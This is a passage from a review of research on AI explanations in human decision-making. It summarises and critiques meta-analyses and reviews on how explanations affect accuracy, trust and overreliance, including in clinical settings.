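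In these studies, small groups discussed tools they had not used on patients. The HIV prototype was a fixed mock-up with three hypothetical patients, and none of the intensive care staff had worked with AI-driven decision support. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most at first and less once staff have learned to trust a system. This is plausible, but it is based on what participants predicted in single interviews of up to an hour. Following the same staff over several months would test it.

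### Preferences for formats

Lay people also want explanations for different purposes. Jin and colleagues, whose participants chose and sorted cards showing different explanation formats, list purposes that include resolving a disagreement with the AI, detecting bias, learning from the AI and improving the predicted outcome. A single ranking of formats therefore misses differences in what people need. For example, someone whose loan was refused may want to know what to change, while an approved applicant has no reason to ask.

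*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) surveyed consumers and found that they preferred a ranking of important features to a counterfactual when a loan was approved, but had no significant preference among the three formats tested when it was refused. Counterfactuals were unpopular overall, despite their popularity among researchers, but they did relatively better for refusals, the situation for which Wachter and colleagues had proposed them.

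Such preferences help designers predict what people will welcome, but they are poor evidence about which format leads to better decisions, because the survey gave respondents no advice to accept or reject. Where researchers have measured both, people's preferences have sometimes differed from what helped them. About half of the viewers of the highway videos ranked last the combination that had helped them most. The clinicians' wish for explanations is limited evidence for a similar reason. They did not have to decide during the interviews whether a particular alert was false, so they could say when they would look at the reasons but not whether looking would have helped.

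## Reviews and meta-analyses

Most experiments on explanations are too small to detect a modest effect. The lending pilot would have needed almost three times as many people to have a good chance of detecting the difference it found. A meta-analysis averages the results of many experiments, which gives a more precise estimate and shows how much the results vary. Other reviews gather studies by a stated procedure but describe or count the results instead of averaging them.

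### What pooling can settle

Experiments use different tasks and scales, so a meta-analysis usually converts each result to a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = (average with explanations - average without) / standard deviation

If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a difference of 0.10 is a gain of 1.5 points.

The conversion can make the same gain look larger in a longer experiment, because the standard deviation depends partly on how many decisions each person makes. Suppose everyone's true accuracy is 65%. Luck alone then produces a standard deviation of about 14 points over 12 loans, but only 7 points over 50. A 2-point gain would count as about 0.15 standard deviations in the shorter experiment and 0.30 in the longer one.

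Meta-analysts usually assume that the true effect differs between experiments. A confidence interval gives the plausible range for the average effect, while a prediction interval gives the plausible range for the true effect in a new experiment of the same kind. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) pooled 11 comparisons of AI advice with and without explanations, with 999 observations in total. The average effect on accuracy was 0.07, with a confidence interval from -0.15 to 0.30 and a much wider prediction interval from -0.59 to 0.74. Explanations could therefore greatly improve accuracy in one setting and seriously reduce it in another, even if their average effect is close to zero.

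Pooling experiments is less reliable for explaining why their results differ. Researchers randomly assign participants to explanations, but they don't choose the task for each experiment at random. If most experiments on counterfactual explanations use loan decisions and most experiments on explanations that show similar cases use photographs, a difference between the two averages may come from the task.

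Flaws in the original experiments also carry over into a pooled average. Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design, conduct or reporting distorted its result. Reviewers often judge it with a checklist from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. The checklist covers random assignment of participants, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, measurement and selective reporting.

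### Explanations and accuracy

Haag published the largest meta-analysis of how explanations affect accuracy, covering 33 studies from 27 articles. Each study compared separate groups of people and measured the share of correct decisions on tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Comparison | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval | Comparisons | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations and no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 | 38 | 4,589 |
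| AI with explanations and AI advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 | 68 | 7,706 |

Most of the benefit of an AI that explains its advice therefore comes from the advice itself. With a standard deviation of 15 points in accuracy, the explanations add about 1.4 points.

People could achieve a gain that small without getting better at judging the advice. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, they could do so by following its advice 2.7 percentage points more often, whether the advice is right or wrong.

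Haag could not test whether the gain depended on the AI's accuracy, because too few studies reported accuracy or it varied too little between them.

The real effect may be even smaller, because the studies with the most serious flaws reported the largest gains over AI advice alone.

| Risk of bias | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | -0.04 to 0.14 |
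| Some concerns | 0.11 | -0.04 to 0.25 |
| High | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

These groups differed significantly (p = 0.02). Common problems were not reporting how people were assigned to groups and excluding participants afterwards. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (95% confidence interval from -0.01 to 0.15).

However, only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways. When Haag compared AI with explanations to no AI, the effect was instead larger in low-risk studies (0.62) than in those with some concerns (0.37), but the difference was not significant.

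The interval from 0.01 to 0.16 may also be too narrow, because the analysis treats comparisons that share a control group as independent. Many experiments compared several explanations with the same control group. Haag divided that group's size among the comparisons, which avoids counting its members repeatedly. But if the group happened to do badly, all the explanations compared with it would still look better than they should.

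About half of the variation between results was beyond what chance would produce. A rough calculation from this figure and the sample sizes gives a prediction interval from about -0.3 to 0.5. When Haag removed the five most unusual comparisons, the share of variation beyond chance fell to 15%, while the average hardly changed. Haag concludes that a few unusual conditions caused most of the variation, but removing the most extreme results always makes the rest look more alike.

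Haag's result is close to Schemmer and colleagues' earlier estimate of 0.07, but the two are not independent because they share some experiments. Schemmer and colleagues counted a confidence score as a kind of explanation, but some participants in Haag's no-explanation group saw one. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024) is a workshop version of the same meta-analysis, so it adds no separate evidence.

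### Formats and cognitive fit

Haag also pooled the effects of three types of explanation, each compared with AI advice alone.

| Category | What it includes | Standardised mean difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Feature contributions and global feature importance | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based | Similar cases | 0.07 | -0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual | Counterfactuals and anchors, a kind of rule | -0.02 | -0.26 to 0.21 |

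Only the first effect was significant, but the three did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.49). Haag concludes that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance. This conclusion is too strong, because the estimates for examples and counterfactuals are imprecise. The gap between feature attribution and counterfactuals is 0.13, with a confidence interval from roughly -0.1 to 0.4, so feature attribution could be much better than counterfactuals or no better.

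The categories also combine formats that tell users different things, such as feature contributions and global feature importance. Predicted consequences were not a category.

Haag explains the lack of a difference using cognitive fit, a theory Iris Vessey published in 1991 to account for conflicting results in experiments comparing graphs with tables. According to the theory, a task requires certain mental operations, and a display makes some operations easier than others. People can work directly from a display that suits the task, but otherwise they must first convert the information into a usable form, which takes effort and leads to mistakes.

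For example, a lender looking for clerical errors can use feature contributions, because a large negative bar for the credit score shows what to check. An applicant who wants to know what to change can read the answer from a counterfactual but would have to work it out from feature contributions. If each format helps with some tasks and hinders others, its average effect over many tasks could be close to zero.

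Haag cites several experiments that fit this account. In a medical image task by Herm (2023), people reported less mental effort and performed better with explanations of why the model gave its output than with explanations of how the model works or how its output could change. Kuhl and colleagues (2023) found that counterfactuals can help when people are exploring or learning. Carton and colleagues (2020) found that feature contributions gave little or no benefit when people quickly judged whether online comments were toxic.

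Haag's meta-analysis does not test the theory, however, because it did not rate how well each explanation suited its task. Without such ratings, any result can be made to match the theory by deciding afterward whether the explanation suited the task. A better test would be to predict which of two explanation formats will work better on each of two tasks, then give people both formats on both tasks. The experiment by Cohen and colleagues came close to this. Written explanations seemed to help more with logic questions than with visual puzzles, but the two tasks also used different AI models.

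### People and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) asked more broadly whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The table compares people working with AI to two baselines.

| Baseline | With explanations (142 results) | Without explanations (228 results) |
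|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| People alone or AI alone, whichever did better | -0.25 | -0.21 |

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people did better with AI than without it, but not as well as the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They found that explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and they suggest that researchers give explanations less attention.

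This result is compatible with Haag's small positive effect of 0.09. With people alone as the baseline, the difference between results with and without explanations was -0.03, and its confidence interval, roughly -0.20 to 0.14, includes Haag's estimate. The comparison is less direct than Haag's, because many of the results with explanations come from different experiments than those without.

In October 2026, the same team published an automated update in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used language models to search for papers, select which to include and extract the results. The update covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (-0.35). This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (p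 = 0.002).

That finding does not contradict the 2024 analysis, which mostly covered non-generative AI. Explanations from generative AI are often prose, which may affect people differently from highlights or bars. The update does not report results by type of explanation, so it cannot show whether prose caused the difference in results.

The choice of baseline is a more serious problem. Suppose that AIs with explanations raise people's accuracy from 60% to 75% in one set of experiments, and AIs without explanations raise it from 60% to 70% in another. The explanations appear to add 5 points, but the AIs in the first set may have been more accurate. The update found larger gains where the AI was better at the task than people were (p = 0.007) and where people and AI divided the work (p = 0.005). If explanations were more common in such experiments, they would seem to help even if they had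 no effect. Haag avoided this problem by comparing each AI with and without explanations.

Vaccaro and colleagues also describe this part of the update as exploratory. They tested each characteristic of the experiments separately and did not correct for the number of tests. The 2024 analysis tested 12 characteristics against each of the two baselines. A strict correction for 24 tests would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.002, so the result for explanations would be borderline.

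It can also be hard to judge whether a generative AI "explained" its answer, because many models give reasons without being asked. In the update, a language model made that judgement for each paper. A second model rechecked 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but Vaccaro and colleagues say larger audits should also check how the models classified the experiments.

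### Explanations and trust

*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) pooled 90 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variance in trust. If the correlation came from experiments with two equal groups, it would correspond to a standardised mean difference of about 0.40, far larger than Haag's 0.09 for accuracy.

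The studies probably did not all have that design. Atf and Lewis do not explain how they coded explainability. It could mean whether people received an explanation in some studies and how explainable they found the system in others. Studies of the second kind provide little evidence about cause and effect, because people who like a system tend to rate it highly on everything.

The results are also surprisingly consistent. The published variation between studies implies that most correlations lie between about 0.01 and 0.37, with almost none negative. Yet several experiments found that explanations left trust unchanged or lowered it. This mismatch could arise if many of the included studies correlated one rating with another.

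The paper has other weaknesses. Thirty of the 90 studies measured trust with qualitative methods such as interviews and observation, and Atf and Lewis do not describe how they obtained correlations from those studies. They give the main correlation as 0.196 in one place and 0.194 in another, with very different test statistics. They also count the studies that used each explanation format, including 40 with interactive dashboards and 25 with prose, but report no separate result for any format.

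*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a smaller review by Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, covers ten studies published by March 2023. Explanations increased clinicians’ trust in AI in five of them and had no effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on factors such as the form of the explanation. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias, and one involved only two physicians.

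Some of the positive results were not experimental comparisons. In a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, those who found an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. In another study, 70% of pathology specialists agreed that explanations had increased their trust, but people can be wrong about what influenced them.

### Counting results in medicine

Three recent reviews count how often explanations helped. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) covers 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. The other two, on medical decisions and medical imaging, were mentioned earlier with the experiments on clinicians.

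| Review | Trust | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* | Higher in 4 of 10 studies, lower in 3, no effect in 3 | Better in 5 of 13 studies, worse in 2, no effect in 6 |
| *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* | Higher in 24 of 33 assessments | Better in 23 of 34 studies |
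| Strong and colleagues | No separate count for explanations | Easier interpretation and better accuracy in 38 of 53 studies |

Counts like those in the last two reviews can mislead, although they look much more favourable than Haag's meta-analysis. If the true effect were 0.09, an experiment with 100 people in each group would have only about a 9% chance of finding a significant improvement. If it were 0.52, Haag's estimate for explained AI compared with no AI, the chance would be about 96%. Clinical experiments in which the same doctors work with and without AI can detect smaller effects, but a success rate of two thirds still suggests that in some studies the benefit attributed to explanations came from the advice itself.

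The imaging review counts the whole improvement among neurosurgeons who read brain scans as a success for explanations, although nearly all of it came from the AI's prediction.

The first review in the table reaches more cautious conclusions, partly because it left out studies with fewer than 30 clinicians. Its results also show why counting increases and decreases in trust is a poor way to measure calibration. Some of the decreases occurred when the AI explained wrong advice, and a useful explanation should lower trust in that case. A review that counts every increase in trust as a success would count these decreases as failures.

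Four studies in that review compared types of explanation. Compared with general explanations of the model, explanations of the individual case led to better performance in one study and more agreement with the AI in another. The other two studies compared different explanations of the individual case and found no difference in performance.

### Reviews of overreliance

The reviews warn of overreliance but do not estimate its size. In three of the studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. Strong and colleagues found 22 studies in which the explanation's format mattered, with some explanations increasing mental effort or leading users to overestimate the AI's certainty. Some of these 22 studies must also have reported benefits, since 38 of the 53 studies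 in the review did.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not improve decisions or reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation over one's own judgement even when better information contradicts it. Both very technical and very simple explanations can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among people with little experience of the task or of AI.

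In one of their examples, radiologists read mammograms with heat maps, which improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the heat maps tended to cause overdiagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. In another study, complex explanations increased mental effort and made the advice harder to process.

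Romeo and Conti see more promise in getting people to check the advice. In a study of hiring decisions, people who checked an AI's recommendations more thoroughly made more accurate decisions. Warning them that the AI could make mistakes led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility for the decision did not. Thorough checkers may have been more careful in other ways, so the evidence that checking improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that the warning increases checking.

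The review cannot show how common overreliance is. Its search required terms such as "automation bias" or "over-reliance", so it could miss experiments that tested explanations without using those terms. It also excluded conference papers, although much research on explanations appears at conferences. The studies measured automation bias in different ways, most often as agreement with wrong advice. Some used the weight of advice, which also rises when people follow good advice.

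### Outcomes and formats without a pooled estimate

| Outcome | Pooled effect of explanations | Pooled effect by format |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | Three broad categories |
| Trust | Yes, with unclear coding of explainability | No |
| Agreement with the AI | No | No |
| Overreliance and underreliance | No | No |
| Calibration | No | No |

None of the syntheses cited here gives a pooled effect on any outcome for predicted consequences or for written explanations, although written explanations are now the most common format. Rules and global feature importance have no separate estimates because Haag combined them with other formats.

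Calibration would be difficult to pool because few studies measure it. Strong and colleagues found 57 healthcare studies that measured trust. Of these, 41 mainly used self-reports, and calibration measures were the least common.

Overreliance is easier to find in published experiments, but researchers calculate it in different ways. A meta-analysis would need the number of times people in each group followed right and wrong advice, and ideally their first answers. Many papers do not report this data. Even for accuracy, Haag had to leave out eight articles because their authors did not reply to a request for standard deviations.
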